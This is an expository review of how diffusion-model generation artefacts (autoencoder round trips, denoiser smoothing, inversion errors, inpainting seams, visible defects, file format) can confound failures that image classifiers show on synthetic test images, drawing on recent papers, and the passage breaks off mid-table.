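# Generation artefacts as a confound in failures found with synthetic test images

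## What can a failure on a synthetic test image mean?

Generation artefacts are properties of an image that come from the software that made or edited it rather than from the requested content. Some are visible, such as a dog's malformed leg, and others are too subtle to see, such as a slight loss of fine texture. They matter in testing image classifiers because testers increasingly make test images with diffusion models, the kind of generator behind Stable Diffusion. When a classifier gets such an image wrong, the cause may be the image's content or an artefact.

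An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list. It scores every label and returns the one with the highest score. Testers read that score as the classifier's confidence. Much of the research uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes, including "dog sled", "plate" and "teddy bear". Testers usually run the classifier on photographs held back from its training and count the right answers. They learn little from this count about how the classifier performs in situations that those photographs rarely show.

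Pictures of rare situations are hard to get. According to *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023), staged photography gives good control but is slow and expensive, and it may be infeasible for a subject such as a polar bear. Image search is fast, but for unusual requests it often returns pictures that lack either the object or the setting. ObjectNet, a test set of staged photographs, took 5,982 workers, whereas a generator needs only a sentence per picture. *ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) paired 113 kinds of object with 547 backgrounds, textures and materials, giving nearly 62,000 combinations. Generators also allow graded changes. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) increased snow, fog or a cartoon style in five steps while keeping the scene roughly the same. Snow is a nuisance shift, meaning a change that should not alter the correct label.

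### How a diffusion model makes a test picture

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced the latent variant, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image. An encoder shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns the latent back into pixels. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, while its latent in Stable Diffusion v1.5 has 16,384. The compression drops fine detail that Rombach and colleagues meant to be imperceptible to people, but a classifier may still depend on that detail.

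The other component is a denoising network. During training, the encoder turns a photograph into a latent z, and the training program mixes in random noise ε:

z_t = √α_t · z + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here α_t falls from 1 (a clean latent) to 0 (pure noise) as the step number t rises. The network receives the noisy latent, the step number and a text description of the picture, and learns to predict the added noise, ε. The penalty is the squared difference between its prediction and ε. The network uses the text through cross-attention, which lets each region of the latent draw on the words of the description.

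To make a new picture, the program starts from a latent of pure noise and a prompt. The network estimates the noise, the program removes part of it, and the cycle repeats, for example 50 times, until a clean latent remains for the decoder. At each step the program usually computes one estimate with the prompt and one without, then exaggerates the difference between them so that the result follows the prompt more closely.

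Testers can prompt a text-to-image model with "a backpack in the wheat field" and take "backpack" as the correct label. Some also search for images that the classifier gets wrong. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) began with a generated image that the classifier got right and used a genetic algorithm to make small changes to its starting latent until the classifier's answer changed. The search scored candidates only by the classifier's confidence, so it could stop at any change that flipped the answer, even an uninteresting one.

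The alternative is to edit a real photograph. This requires inversion, which means finding the noise from which the diffusion model would reproduce that photograph. In *EDICT*, Wallace, Gokul and Naik (2022) encode the photograph and run the denoising process backwards under a description of what it shows. They then run the process forwards under a changed description, such as one that names a different dog breed. Editing has a large advantage over plain generation because the tester also has the original and knows how the classifier labelled it. Its weak point is inversion, because the common method is approximate and, as Wallace and colleagues show, can lose content from the photograph before any edit.

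### Four explanations for one mistake

In *LANCE*, Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023) edited a photograph of huskies pulling a sled, turning the huskies into schnauzers. The classifier ResNet-50 correctly labelled the original "dog sled" but did not give the edited image that label.

Prabhu and colleagues suggest that few schnauzers pulled sleds in the training photographs, so ResNet-50 would have learned to recognise a dog sled partly by its huskies. That is a semantic weakness, meaning a tendency to fail on certain content, and it would also show on real photographs of that content. But confidence in "dog sled" also fell when they changed the breed to others that are popular for sledding. The classifier may depend very narrowly on one breed, or the editing may have had a side effect, although accuracy stayed almost the same on photographs that went through the same pipeline without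 a change of content.

If the editor smoothed the fur or left a faint pattern in the snow, and ResNet-50 reacts to this generation artefact, the breed would be irrelevant. A request to turn the huskies into huskies could have produced the same mistake, while a real photograph of a team of schnauzers would not. This explanation is plausible for a convolutional network such as ResNet-50. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026), a study of generated images as training data, cites earlier work in which barely noticeable artefacts damaged the details that separate similar classes, and adds that convolutional networks rely heavily on texture.

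The classifier may also be right. If the sled vanished together with the huskies, the picture is now an out-of-class image and "dog sled" no longer describes it. Prabhu and colleagues found such a case in the class "space bar", where their system changed a typewriter into a stapler, which has no space bar. However, people who judged a random sample of 50 of their edited images found the original label plausible for 95%.

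The share of wrong labels can be far higher among failures than in a random sample. Maryam and colleagues showed human raters the images on which their search had fooled a classifier. The raters accepted some of the diffusion images meant as teddy bears as showing a real object, but only 49% to 56% of those still showed a teddy bear, depending on the size of the search steps. For pizza the figure was 86% to 93%. Wrong labels are more common among failures partly because an image with a wrong label nearly always counts as a mistake. If 50 of 1,000 images have wrong labels and a classifier misses 200, the wrong labels alone could account for a quarter of the misses.

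Finally, the editor may have changed content it wasn't asked to change. When it replaced the huskies with schnauzers, it may also have replaced the snow with a bare forest track. Generators learn which things tend to occur together, and *Causal-Adapter* (2025), a paper on more faithful editing, describes how changing one attribute often changes others. Prabhu and colleagues saw this when they asked a model to change a woman to a middle-aged woman in a picture labelled "miniskirt", and it also changed her clothes. Losing the snow could matter a good deal for recognising the sled. *SpurLens* (2025), an automatic search for misleading cues in multimodal language models, lists snow as such a cue for "dog sled". ImageNet classifiers are different models, but they could have learned the same cue from similar photographs.

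An altered background is also an artefact in a broad sense, because it comes from the editor rather than the request. It should be treated separately, though, because missing snow is ordinary content, and the classifier might also fail on a real photograph of a sled on bare ground. In that case, the tester would have found a real semantic weakness but mislabelled it.

These explanations can also be true at the same time. An artefact might slightly lower the model's confidence in every edited picture, enough to cause a failure on a team of schnauzers but not on a team of huskies.

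### Confounds

A confound is a factor that changes together with the one under test and could produce the same result by itself. The dog-sled test is meant to show the effect of breed, but the edited picture has also passed through the editor, and its snow or sled may have changed too. The tester cannot determine from a single wrong answer which of these differences caused it. Dünkel and colleagues concede that failures on their own benchmark "cannot always be solely attributed to the targeted nuisance concept".

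Vendrow and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion for "a photo of a plate in the grass", and an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of the resulting pictures right. But the plates in these pictures were almost all empty, whereas plates in ImageNet usually hold food. Vendrow and colleagues then used textual inversion, a technique that learns a new "word" for a class from the dataset's own photographs, so that the generator would draw plates as ImageNet shows them. With these plates, the move to grass lowered accuracy only from 90% to 75%. When they asked for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. They also photographed a real plate, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and the results confirmed that emptiness was the problem. The classifier did have a semantic weakness, but the original test made grass look like the cause.

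### Would a real photograph cause the same failure?

By definition, a failure caused by a semantic weakness should recur on a real photograph with the same content. Testing this in the running example would require a photograph of schnauzers pulling a sled through snow. If ResNet-50 misses "dog sled" there as well, the mistake can be explained without the generator. If it recognises the sled, the editing becomes a more likely cause, as does any change in content that the editor made and the photograph does not reproduce.

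Testing one photograph settles little, because a weakness is a tendency to fail and classifiers make occasional mistakes on all kinds of pictures. Prabhu and colleagues describe findings from single images as a reason to look at more images of the class before concluding that a model has a systematic bias. "The same content" is also hard to achieve, because photographs differ in sharpness, size and noise. Dünkel and colleagues compared a set of real bad-weather photographs with their generated ones, and they suspect that such differences explain part of the accuracy drop on the real set. Using a real photograph rules out generation artefacts as the cause of a failure, but it can introduce other confounds.

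Testers have used this check since the early days of the method. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) looked for descriptions that produced more failures than expected and reported that the failures also appeared with other generators and on real pictures from Google Image Search. The check is difficult when photographs are scarce, which is when testers turn to generators. If no suitable photograph exists, the question still has an answer, but the tester has to approach it indirectly.

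The cause of a failure determines what to do next. If the cause is a semantic weakness, the classifier needs more training on photographs that show sleds with many dog breeds. If it is an artefact, the test needs a better editor or a comparison that accounts for the editor's effect. An out-of-class image should be relabelled or discarded. A team that mistakes an artefact for a weakness collects schnauzer photographs to fix a fault that doesn't occur on real photographs. If it dismisses a real weakness as an artefact, it deploys a faulty classifier.

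Generating the missing training pictures as well can help. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 further on their generated images and gained more than 10% on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet objects. But *When Pretty Isn't Useful* starts from the finding that modern generators make unreliable training data, and it gives distorted texture and structure, distorted high frequencies and a loss of diversity as the likely reasons. If an artefact caused the original failure, training on more pictures from the same generator could teach the classifier to cope with the artefact without teaching it anything about schnauzers.

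Besides causing false alarms, the generating process can hide failures by making pictures easier to classify than photographs. Before Zhang and colleagues selected their final test set, they ran CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on the whole pool of generated pictures. It scored between 94% and 96%, against 75% on ImageNet photographs and 67% on ObjectNet, even though the pool consisted of objects in odd places and odd materials. The figures do not show why the pictures were easy, but the generator may draw typical examples that are large and unobstructed, or it may leave traces that happen to help the classifier. In either case, a classifier that recognises a generated team of schnauzers might still miss a real team half hidden behind a snowbank.

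Zhang and colleagues made their test harder by keeping only pictures that four chosen models all got wrong, and then asked people to check the labels. The classifier ResNet-101 scored under 13% on the 4,835 pictures that remained. The human check guards against out-of-class images, but much less against artefacts that people cannot see. If such an artefact makes all four models fail, the picture passes the selection as easily as one with a difficult background.

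## What traces do image generators leave?

Every stage of a diffusion pipeline can leave artefacts. An image made from a prompt goes through a denoising network and a decoder. An edited photograph usually goes through an encoder and an inversion before these steps. The traces in a test image therefore depend on how the tester made it. They sometimes also depend on what the image shows.

### The autoencoder round trip

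Many of the traces are easiest to describe with a frequency spectrum. Any image is a sum of waves, which look like regular stripes of light and dark. Wide stripes have a low frequency and form large shapes, such as a dark sled against snow. Narrow stripes have a high frequency and form fine texture, such as fur, along with the random speckle that a camera's sensor adds. The power spectrum S(ω) gives the average strength of the waves at each frequency ω. In photographs, this strength falls steeply as the frequency rises, roughly in proportion to |ω|^−β with a positive exponent β, so fine detail is weak.

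An autoencoder round trip, which encodes an image and decodes it again with no other change, weakens fine detail further. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) explain this with a probabilistic argument in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*. They treat a photograph as the sum of its content and sensor noise. The encoder turns the photograph into a latent, from which the decoder has to produce a single image. Because the latent is much smaller than the photograph, they assume that it records the content but almost none of the noise.

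Suppose that training penalises the squared difference between the decoder's output and x. Many photographs that differ only in their speckle then share one latent, and the output with the smallest expected penalty is the average of them all, written E[x | z]. The speckle cancels out in this average. The law of total variance shows where it went:

Var(x) = Var(E[x | z]) + E[Var(x | z)]

The left side is the variation among photographs. The first term on the right is the variation among the decoder's outputs, and the second is the variation among photographs with the same latent, which the decoder drops. The second term can't be negative, so the outputs can't vary more than the photographs do. The same is true at each frequency, because the Fourier transform, which splits an image into wave patterns, is linear. The outputs therefore have at most as much power as the photographs, and the shortfall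 is in the high frequencies, where sensor noise dominates.

Real autoencoders don't fully meet these conditions. Their training combines squared error with a perceptual comparison and an adversarial penalty. The penalty rewards outputs that a second network classifies as real, so it can encourage the decoder to add texture that wasn't in the original. Nebioglu and colleagues concede that the latent isn't guaranteed to be independent of the noise. They still expect the loss to persist, because the perceptual comparison ignores sensor noise and the latent grid is eight times smaller than the image in each direction. Their measurements on Stable Diffusion 1.4 are consistent with this. Across images, reconstruction error correlated at 0.94 with the amount of fine detail in the original, and the correlation was nearly the same in two later models, SDXL and FLUX.1.

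The size of the artefact depends on the image's content. In one study's inpainted images, the spectrum differed from the original's by about 50% more in cluttered indoor scenes than in portraits, even though the edited regions were smaller. Replacing plain snow with a forest track could therefore enlarge the artefact as well as change the scene.

Nebioglu and colleagues used inpainting to measure how much of the spectral change comes from the autoencoder. Inpainting regenerates a masked part of a photograph and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. They compared the spectrum of the unedited background with that of the original photograph. Full inpainting shifted the background's spectrum by 18.4 on their distance scale. The autoencoder round trip alone shifted it by 17.9, or 97.3% of the total, and adding the denoiser contributed another 1.6%. A factorial experiment in the same paper also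 suggests that the round trip causes the shift.

The denoiser could hardly have contributed more, because the background's latent stayed frozen while it ran. The figures show that decoding accounts for nearly all the change in areas the editor left alone, but they don't measure the denoiser's share in areas it generates. Even so, 43% of the total pixel change in a standard inpainted image lay outside the region the user had asked to edit.

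People can sometimes see this loss. Nebioglu and colleagues asked 153 participants whether single images were real or edited. The participants recognised 63.8% of standard inpainted images as edited, but only 56.2% when the original background pixels were restored. For portraits edited away from the face, where the decoder had slightly altered the face, restoring the pixels lowered recognition from 70.6% to 55.1%. Recognition hardly changed for indoor scenes.

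A decoder can also add a faint texture of its own as it enlarges the latent to full size in several steps. This texture repeats at fixed intervals and appears as sharp peaks in the spectrum. *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues, 2025) shows such peaks for Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL-E 3. They typically have periods of 4, 8 or 16 pixels, and each generator has its own arrangement. Fainter peaks also appeared in photographs that had only been through an autoencoder.

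A simple program that measured the spectrum where peaks were expected flagged every Midjourney image in the test and 98.5% of those from DALL-E 3, but only 54% of those from SDXL. When Mandelli and colleagues erased the peaks, only one of the five best neural detectors lost around half its detections on average, so the others must have relied mainly on different traces.

### The denoiser and sampler

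Random noise is equally strong at all frequencies, whereas a photograph is weak at the high ones. The noise added during training therefore hides fine detail, such as fur, well before it hides coarse structure, such as the outline of a sled, as *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) explains. Generation reverses this order, and measurements in *Colored Noise Diffusion Sampling* (2026) show that coarse structure settles early while fine detail takes its final form only at the very end. Neural networks also tend to learn smooth structure before fine variation, which is known as spectral bias. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Order within Chaos*, argue that this bias leaves generated textures smoother than real ones.

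The evidence mostly supports them. *Harnessing Frequency Spectrum Insights for Image Copyright Protection Against Diffusion Models* (2025) compared generated images with the generators' own training data. Most spectral features had similarity scores above 0.95, and the exceptions were high-frequency components. *Correction Training for Diffusion Models* (2026) reports too little power in ordinary samples, especially at high frequencies. Six rounds of its proposed correction brought the spectrum close to that of real images, but more rounds could push the power too high.

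*When Pretty Isn't Useful* cites earlier work in which diffusion images often shifted the other way, towards high frequencies. A tester therefore can't assume that a generator blurs its images, or that blurring photographs will imitate its artefacts.

The denoiser also leaves traces in coarser structure. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) took 1,000 photographs, ran each partway back towards noise and regenerated it with Stable Diffusion 1.4 or 2.1. They scored the results with a detector built on DINOv3, a general-purpose vision network. They had trained the detector to distinguish 162,000 Stable Diffusion 1.4 images from as many ImageNet photographs.

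An autoencoder round trip alone reduced the share of photographs that the detector correctly classified as real only from 97.9% to 95.5%. But taking the photographs even a short way towards noise and back pushed the detector's average score past the threshold for "generated", although the copies still looked nearly identical to the originals.

Cozzolino and colleagues then built hybrids from the low frequencies of one version and the high frequencies of the other. The detector's output depended mostly on the low frequencies. It shifted towards "real" when these came from the photograph and towards "generated" when they came from the regenerated copy. The regenerated latents were also less varied than the originals. Cozzolino and colleagues leave open how diffusion produces these traces.

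So the denoiser leaves its own trace where it rewrites the latent, and an experiment on frozen background could not reveal it. The regenerated copies also contain inversion errors, but Cozzolino and colleagues think these are an unlikely explanation because the detector was not trained on inverted images. The detector also identified images that other generators had made from prompts.

Prompt guidance, which exaggerates the difference between the noise estimates with the prompt (ε_c) and with an empty prompt (ε_∅), is another source of distortion. A weight w sets its strength:

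ε_guided = ε_∅ + w · (ε_c − ε_∅)

At w = 1, this is the network's estimate for the prompt. Above 1, the sampler moves beyond both estimates to a value the network did not predict, and it multiplies any error in their difference by w. Strong guidance is a particular problem for reproducing an existing photograph.

### Inversion

The common inversion method builds on DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh randomness, so the same starting noise always gives the same picture. It moves from the latent z_t to the latent z_s at the next, less noisy step as follows:

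z_s = √α_s · (z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε̂(z_t)) / √α_t + √(1 − α_s) · ε̂(z_t)

Here ε̂(z_t) is the network's noise estimate for z_t, and α is the noise schedule from the description of training. The first term contains the clean latent that this estimate implies, and the second adds back some of the estimated noise.

DDIM inversion applies the same formula in the opposite direction, from a photograph's clean latent towards noise. Retracing a denoising step exactly would require the noise estimate for the noisier latent, but that latent is not yet known, so the inversion uses the estimate for the current one. The two estimates are usually similar for neighbouring steps, but the differences accumulate over, say, 50 steps. In the experiments by Cozzolino and colleagues, photographs kept their content when the inversion went no more than 60% of the way to noise. After a full inversion, the regenerated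 image often differed in content as well as in its pixels.

Guidance makes this worse because its weight w also multiplies the mismatch between the estimates made on the way to noise and those made on the way back. Cozzolino and colleagues kept w at 1 for this reason. An editor that turns huskies into schnauzers can't easily keep w that low, since it needs strong guidance for the new caption to take effect.

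Null-text inversion is a way round the conflict, and Prabhu and colleagues used it for their dog-sled edits. It first inverts the photograph with weak guidance and stores the latent at every step. It then denoises with strong guidance, but adjusts the numerical representation of the empty prompt at each step k so that the result lands close to the stored latent:

minimise over ∅_k: ‖z_{k−1} − S(ẑ_k, ∅_k, c)‖²

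Here z_{k−1} is the stored latent, ẑ_k is the latent the new denoising run has reached, c is the caption, and S performs one denoising step. The network itself stays unchanged.

The method fits the photograph's latent, so even a perfect fit would still leave the losses from encoding and decoding the photograph with the autoencoder. It also uses the original caption for this fit, so once the editor changes the caption, no stored latent shows what the edited picture should look like.

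The editor also copies attention maps from the original into the edited run to preserve the rest of the scene. These maps control how parts of the image draw on one another. Prabhu and colleagues found that larger changes, such as a new background or new weather, required copying the self-attention maps for a smaller fraction of the steps. Background edits may therefore cause more unintended changes than small edits, which complicates comparing a classifier's sensitivity to the two.

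### Inpainting and its seams

Inpainting can avoid inverting the photograph. In the version that Wang and colleagues analyse, the program combines two latents after every denoising step:

z_{t−1} = m · z_gen + (1 − m) · z_photo

The mask m is 1 in the region to edit and 0 elsewhere. The program keeps the network's output inside the mask and inserts the photograph's latent outside it, noised to match the current denoising step. The two parts meet at a hard border, and the decoder has to turn them into one continuous picture.

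Wang and colleagues argue that the differences between neighbouring pixels are small inside a generated region and increase sharply at its border. Their proof assumes that generated regions have smaller local differences than authentic ones because they lack sensor noise. This is plausible on average, but smoothness alone doesn't identify a generated region, since real walls and clear skies are smooth too. Wang and colleagues therefore add a second network that takes account of what the image shows.

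If the software pastes the original pixels back outside the mask after decoding, the background loses the autoencoder's trace, but a different seam appears where original pixels meet decoded ones. Nebioglu and colleagues tested seven ways of joining the two, from a hard edge to gradual blending. Detection accuracy stayed between 53% and 62%, where 50% is guessing, so the seam helped the detectors little. It could still affect an ImageNet classifier, for example if it crosses the object.

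Adobe Photoshop's Generative Fill and the "only masked" setting in Automatic1111, an interface for Stable Diffusion, already preserve the background in a similar way. The same request can therefore leave a trace across the whole picture or only in the edited part, depending on the software and its settings.

### Visible defects

Other artefacts are mistakes that an attentive person can spot. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) sorted these into five types in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. They labelled 218 of the harder images in their study, and one image could contain several types.

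| Type of defect | Examples | Share of labelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Functional implausibility | Slack guitar strings, a backpack strap that merges with a jacket | 58.7% |
| Anatomical implausibility | Extra fingers, an overlong neck | 51.4% |
| Stylistic artefact | Waxy skin, a cinematic look | 39.0% |
| Violation of physics | Shadows that point in different directions | 9.2% |
| Sociocultural implausibility | Swimwear at a funeral | 5.5% |

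The study's images all show people, so the shares would probably differ for a test set of objects. Functional implausibilities deserve particular attention in such a set, because a classifier may recognise an object by its working parts. One of the study's examples, a tennis racket with an asymmetrical head and loose strings, is both a defective picture and a less typical racket. Sociocultural implausibilities need more care, because an unusual scene is not an artefact if the tester asked for it, as with a plate in the grass or schnauzers in front of a sled.

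In the main phase of a study by Kamali and colleagues, 37,568 participants gave 539,749 answers on whether images were real photographs or generated by Midjourney, Firefly or Stable Diffusion. Excluding the images that were easiest to judge, participants recognised 76% of the generated images and 74% of the photographs. Accuracy on generated images rose with viewing time, from 72% after one second to 77% after five and 82% after twenty. Unlimited viewing improved accuracy most for images with functional implausibilities, by 18 percentage points. A quick human check of a test set will therefore miss many defects of this kind.

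Kamali and colleagues picked the 450 most realistic-looking images they could from more than 3,000 generated ones. They then generated 482 more from some of the same prompts and kept them all, and 84% of these were easier to recognise as generated than the hand-picked versions. An automatically made test set is closer to the unselected images, unless the tester filters it.

Newer generators make fewer such mistakes but still make some. *SalArt-VQA* (2026), a benchmark of visible defects, used images from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2. Imagen 4 produced the fewest obvious structural defects, while Midjourney's were most often in hands and limbs. The benchmark also lists wrong numbers of wheels and handles as defects, which could matter for classes such as vehicles and cups.

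### File format, resolution and resizing

Some differences between real and generated images come from how people store and prepare the files. Nebioglu and colleagues note that photographs are typically JPEG files, whereas generated images are often PNG files, a format that loses no information. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and Mandelli and colleagues point out that this leaves a regular grid in the spectrum. The grid has the same period as some peaks from decoders, so it can hide them. Resizing and rotation also leave traces, because the software calculates new pixels from neighbouring ones.

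A careless tester might compare JPEG photographs of various sizes with generated PNG pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels and let the classifier's preparation step shrink everything to 224 by 224. The generated pictures would then have been compressed and shrunk differently from the photographs, even if the generator had left no trace.

These differences are easy to remove, unlike the artefacts of a decoder or denoiser. Nebioglu and colleagues saved their real and edited images with the same JPEG procedure and settings. Testers can likewise crop and resize the original photographs the same way as the edited versions before comparing the classifier's answers. This makes the final processing steps the same, but it can't undo a photograph's earlier compression.

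### How detectable are the traces?

The traces can be very easy for a neural network to find, even in pictures that look real to people. In *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?*, You, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained ordinary image classifiers to separate photographs from generated images. For ImageNet, they used 100,000 images of each kind for training and 50,000 of each for testing. ResNet-50, the network from the dog-sled example, reached 99.95% accuracy on images from the generator U-ViT-H/2 and 99.73% on larger images from EDM2-XXL. On the EDM2-XXL images, two other architectures reached 95% and 86%. As a control, the classifiers also had to separate two sets of images from the same generator, and their accuracy stayed at 50% to 51%.

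ResNet-50 could identify an image's source even without a malformed object. It was still 99.78% accurate when You and colleagues gave it only the central 16 by 16 pixels of each image, which rarely contain a recognisable object. It also did well with only the high frequencies, and struggled only when they removed all but the very lowest ones. For text-to-image models, they set a harder task, in which ResNet-50 had to classify each image as a photograph or the output of PixArt-α, SDXL or Playground v2.5. With 10,000 training images from each source, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

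Nineteen graduate students with machine learning experience took similar tests on large, high-resolution screens and could zoom in. The classifiers clearly outperformed them at telling photographs from generated images. The students performed close to chance at telling apart the outputs of two similar generators, while ResNet-50 scored 99.66%.

These scores may reflect JPEG compression as well as generation artefacts, because ImageNet's photographs are JPEG files. Detection also depended on the images and on how the classifiers were trained. On CIFAR-10, whose pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, classifiers trained from scratch scored between 53% and 57%, while those first trained on ImageNet did far better.

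A related experiment by You et al. is closer to a tester's situation. They took MAE, a network that had learned from ImageNet pictures without labels, kept it fixed and trained only a simple linear classifier on its output. The classifier correctly identified the source of 92% of the ImageNet and U-ViT-H/2 images. The traces were therefore present in the network's internal features, even though it had not been trained to detect them.

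Later generators still leave traces. The largest detector that Cozzolino and colleagues tested was trained only on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. They scored how well it ranked generated images above photographs, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. It scored 99.6 on Flux and 100 on both PixelDiT, released in November 2025, and Scale-RAE, released in January 2026. PixelDiT works directly on pixels, without an autoencoder, so removing the autoencoder does not make generated images undetectable.

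Traces also change as new generators are released. *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that existing detectors did worse on images from GPT Image2 and Nano Banana2, although a method called SAP-DSP gave more stable results. To track such changes, *AIGI-26* (2026) collects 126,600 generated images from 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026. A detector may fail on a new generator only because the old cues have gone, so its failure is weak evidence that the images are free of artefacts.

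## Do classifiers change their answers because of these traces?

Detecting a generated image shows that it contains a trace, but not that an object classifier would answer differently without that trace, because the two programs use different information. *AEROBLADE* (2024), for instance, identifies images from latent diffusion models by how accurately an autoencoder can reconstruct them. An ImageNet classifier never calculates this reconstruction error.

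### Why a detectable trace can leave the answer unchanged

A classifier may pick up a trace internally and still ignore it. You and colleagues found traces in the features of MAE, although nobody had trained it to detect them. The effect on the answer depends on how the network's last layer uses such features. That layer usually gives each label k a score:

s_k = w_k · h + b_k

Here h is the list of features that the network has computed for the image, while w_k and b_k are the weights and offset it has learned for the label. Suppose a trace shifts the features from h to h + d. The lead of the winning label a over another label b then changes by:

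(w_a − w_b) · d

A trace changes the classifier's answer only if it wipes out the top label's lead over at least one other label. A detector can use any direction in which the features of real and generated images differ. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features before its last layer. With 1,000 labels, the differences between the last layer's weight vectors span at most 999 dimensions. That leaves at least 1,049 dimensions in which a trace can shift the features without affecting any label's lead, and a detector could still detect it every time.

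Whether a trace changes the answer also depends on the size of the lead. If "dog sled" leads by 4 points, a trace that lowers its score by half a point won't change the answer, but the same trace would reverse a lead of 0.3. Leads are often smaller on unusual content, so the same trace could leave the answer unchanged for a picture of huskies but change it for a picture of schnauzers.

A classifier can also learn to rely on a trace if doing so helps it in training. In *The Risk of Image Generator-Specific Traces in Synthetic Training Data*, Wimmer, Söllinger and Uhl (2024) trained a network to tell genuine product security labels from peeled-off ones. With real scans of both kinds, it recognised 99% of the genuine labels. When they replaced only the training scans of genuine labels with generated images, recognition of real genuine labels fell to 42% with a diffusion model and 12% with a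 GAN, an older type of generator. The network had apparently learned to treat the generator's trace as a sign of a genuine label. When the same generator produced the training images for both kinds of label, the figures were 88% and 99%.

An ImageNet classifier trained only on photographs could not have learned such a shortcut, but a trace can still affect it by disturbing features it uses for recognition, such as texture.

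### Reliance on texture and fine detail

The best-known evidence that classifiers rely on texture is an experiment by Geirhos and colleagues. They combined the shape of one object with the texture of another in pictures, for example a boat with the texture of a chair. Convolutional networks tended to name the object the texture came from, whereas people tended to name the one the shape came from. Since generators often alter fine texture, such networks looked vulnerable to the traces generators leave.

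Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute this interpretation in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They point out that the texture in these pictures filled the background as well as the object, and carried some colour and local shape. The participants also answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have drawn their attention to shape. A forced choice between two cues shows which one a network's answers follow more often, but not how well it would classify images without the other.

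Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from 800 ImageNet photographs in 16 broad categories. A conventionally trained ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy after a filter smoothed the texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which disrupts the overall shape. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up local shapes, it kept only 28%, compared with 76% for people. ResNet-50 kept 62% on the finer grid when trained with newer methods, and the more recent network ConvNeXtV2 kept 65%.

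These results weaken the claim that convolutional networks depend mainly on texture, but they don't show that texture is unimportant. Losing a fifth of the correct answers would be a large effect in a test of dog sleds. The filter also left about half of the high-frequency energy. A ResNet-50 had already classified most of the photographs with high confidence, and sorting images into 16 broad categories requires less detail than sorting them into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. A classifier that has to separate similar dog breeds could lose more correct answers.

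Frequency experiments also show that fine detail is informative. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* cites work by Gavrikov and Keuper for the view that convolutional networks favour high frequencies. In its own experiments, a ResNet-50 trained and tested on photographs from 200 ImageNet classes was right 73.0% of the time. Its accuracy was 51.6% with only the high frequencies and 64.5% with only the low frequencies, while guessing would give 0.5%. Both ranges therefore contain much of the information, and a network given the full image may be able to compensate for damage to one of them.

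### Training on round-tripped photographs

The supplement to *When Pretty Isn't Useful* isolates the effect of the autoencoder by training a ResNet-50 on photographs that had been encoded and decoded, 500 for each of the 200 classes, and testing it on unaltered photographs. It then repeats the experiment with high-frequency and low-frequency versions of the images.

| Version of the images | No round trip in training | Stable Diffusion 1.5 autoencoder | SDXL autoencoder | Flux autoencoder |
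|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 73.0% | 70.5% | 69.7% | 70.6% |
| High frequencies only | 51.6% | 37.6% | 37.1% | 37.7% |
| Low frequencies only | 64.5% | 63.1% | 62.8% | 63.4% |

No prompt or denoiser was involved, and the photographs kept their content, so the autoencoder is the likely cause of the drop. With 10,000 test photographs, the sampling error of each figure is about half a percentage point. The differences between the three autoencoders are too small to rank them. The loss is around 14 points at high frequencies but about 3 for whole images, which suggests that the network learned to rely on the coarser structure that the autoencoder preserved.

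Here the network was trained on altered images and tested on photographs, the reverse of a test with synthetic images. In a synthetic test, a network trained on photographs may rely on detail that the altered images lack, and it has no opportunity to adapt. The loss could be larger or smaller than 3 points, and the table doesn't show which.

In *The Learnability Gap in Medical Latent Diffusion*, Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz (2026) also retrained classifiers on round-tripped images, using five autoencoders and four collections of chest X-rays, skin photographs, CT scans and heart ultrasound images. These classifiers performed about as well as classifiers trained on the originals, with no significant difference overall (p = 0.375). For ordinary photographs, *Controlling Latent Diffusion Using Latent CLIP* (2025) reports that versions of CLIP working directly on latents were about as accurate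 on ImageNet as versions working on pixels.

Both results indicate that most of the information needed for classification survives encoding, but they provide little evidence about classifiers trained on unaltered photographs. There was also an exception to the medical average. With the autoencoder MedVAE, which reconstructed chest X-rays poorly, average per-class accuracy on 19 X-ray findings fell from 26.3% to 20.5%.

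### Testing on round-tripped photographs

The clearest measurement of whether these traces change a model's answers comes from text reading. In *TokBench*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) collected 76,126 words that an existing text-reading network had read correctly in 6,000 photographs and scanned documents. They put the images through various autoencoders and ran the same network again without retraining it. An answer counted as correct only if every letter was right, including its case. As a control, they resized the images in the same way without using an autoencoder.

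The table shows the share of words that the network still read correctly when the autoencoder worked at 512 by 512 pixels.

| Processing | Small text | Medium text | Large text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing only | 92.5% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
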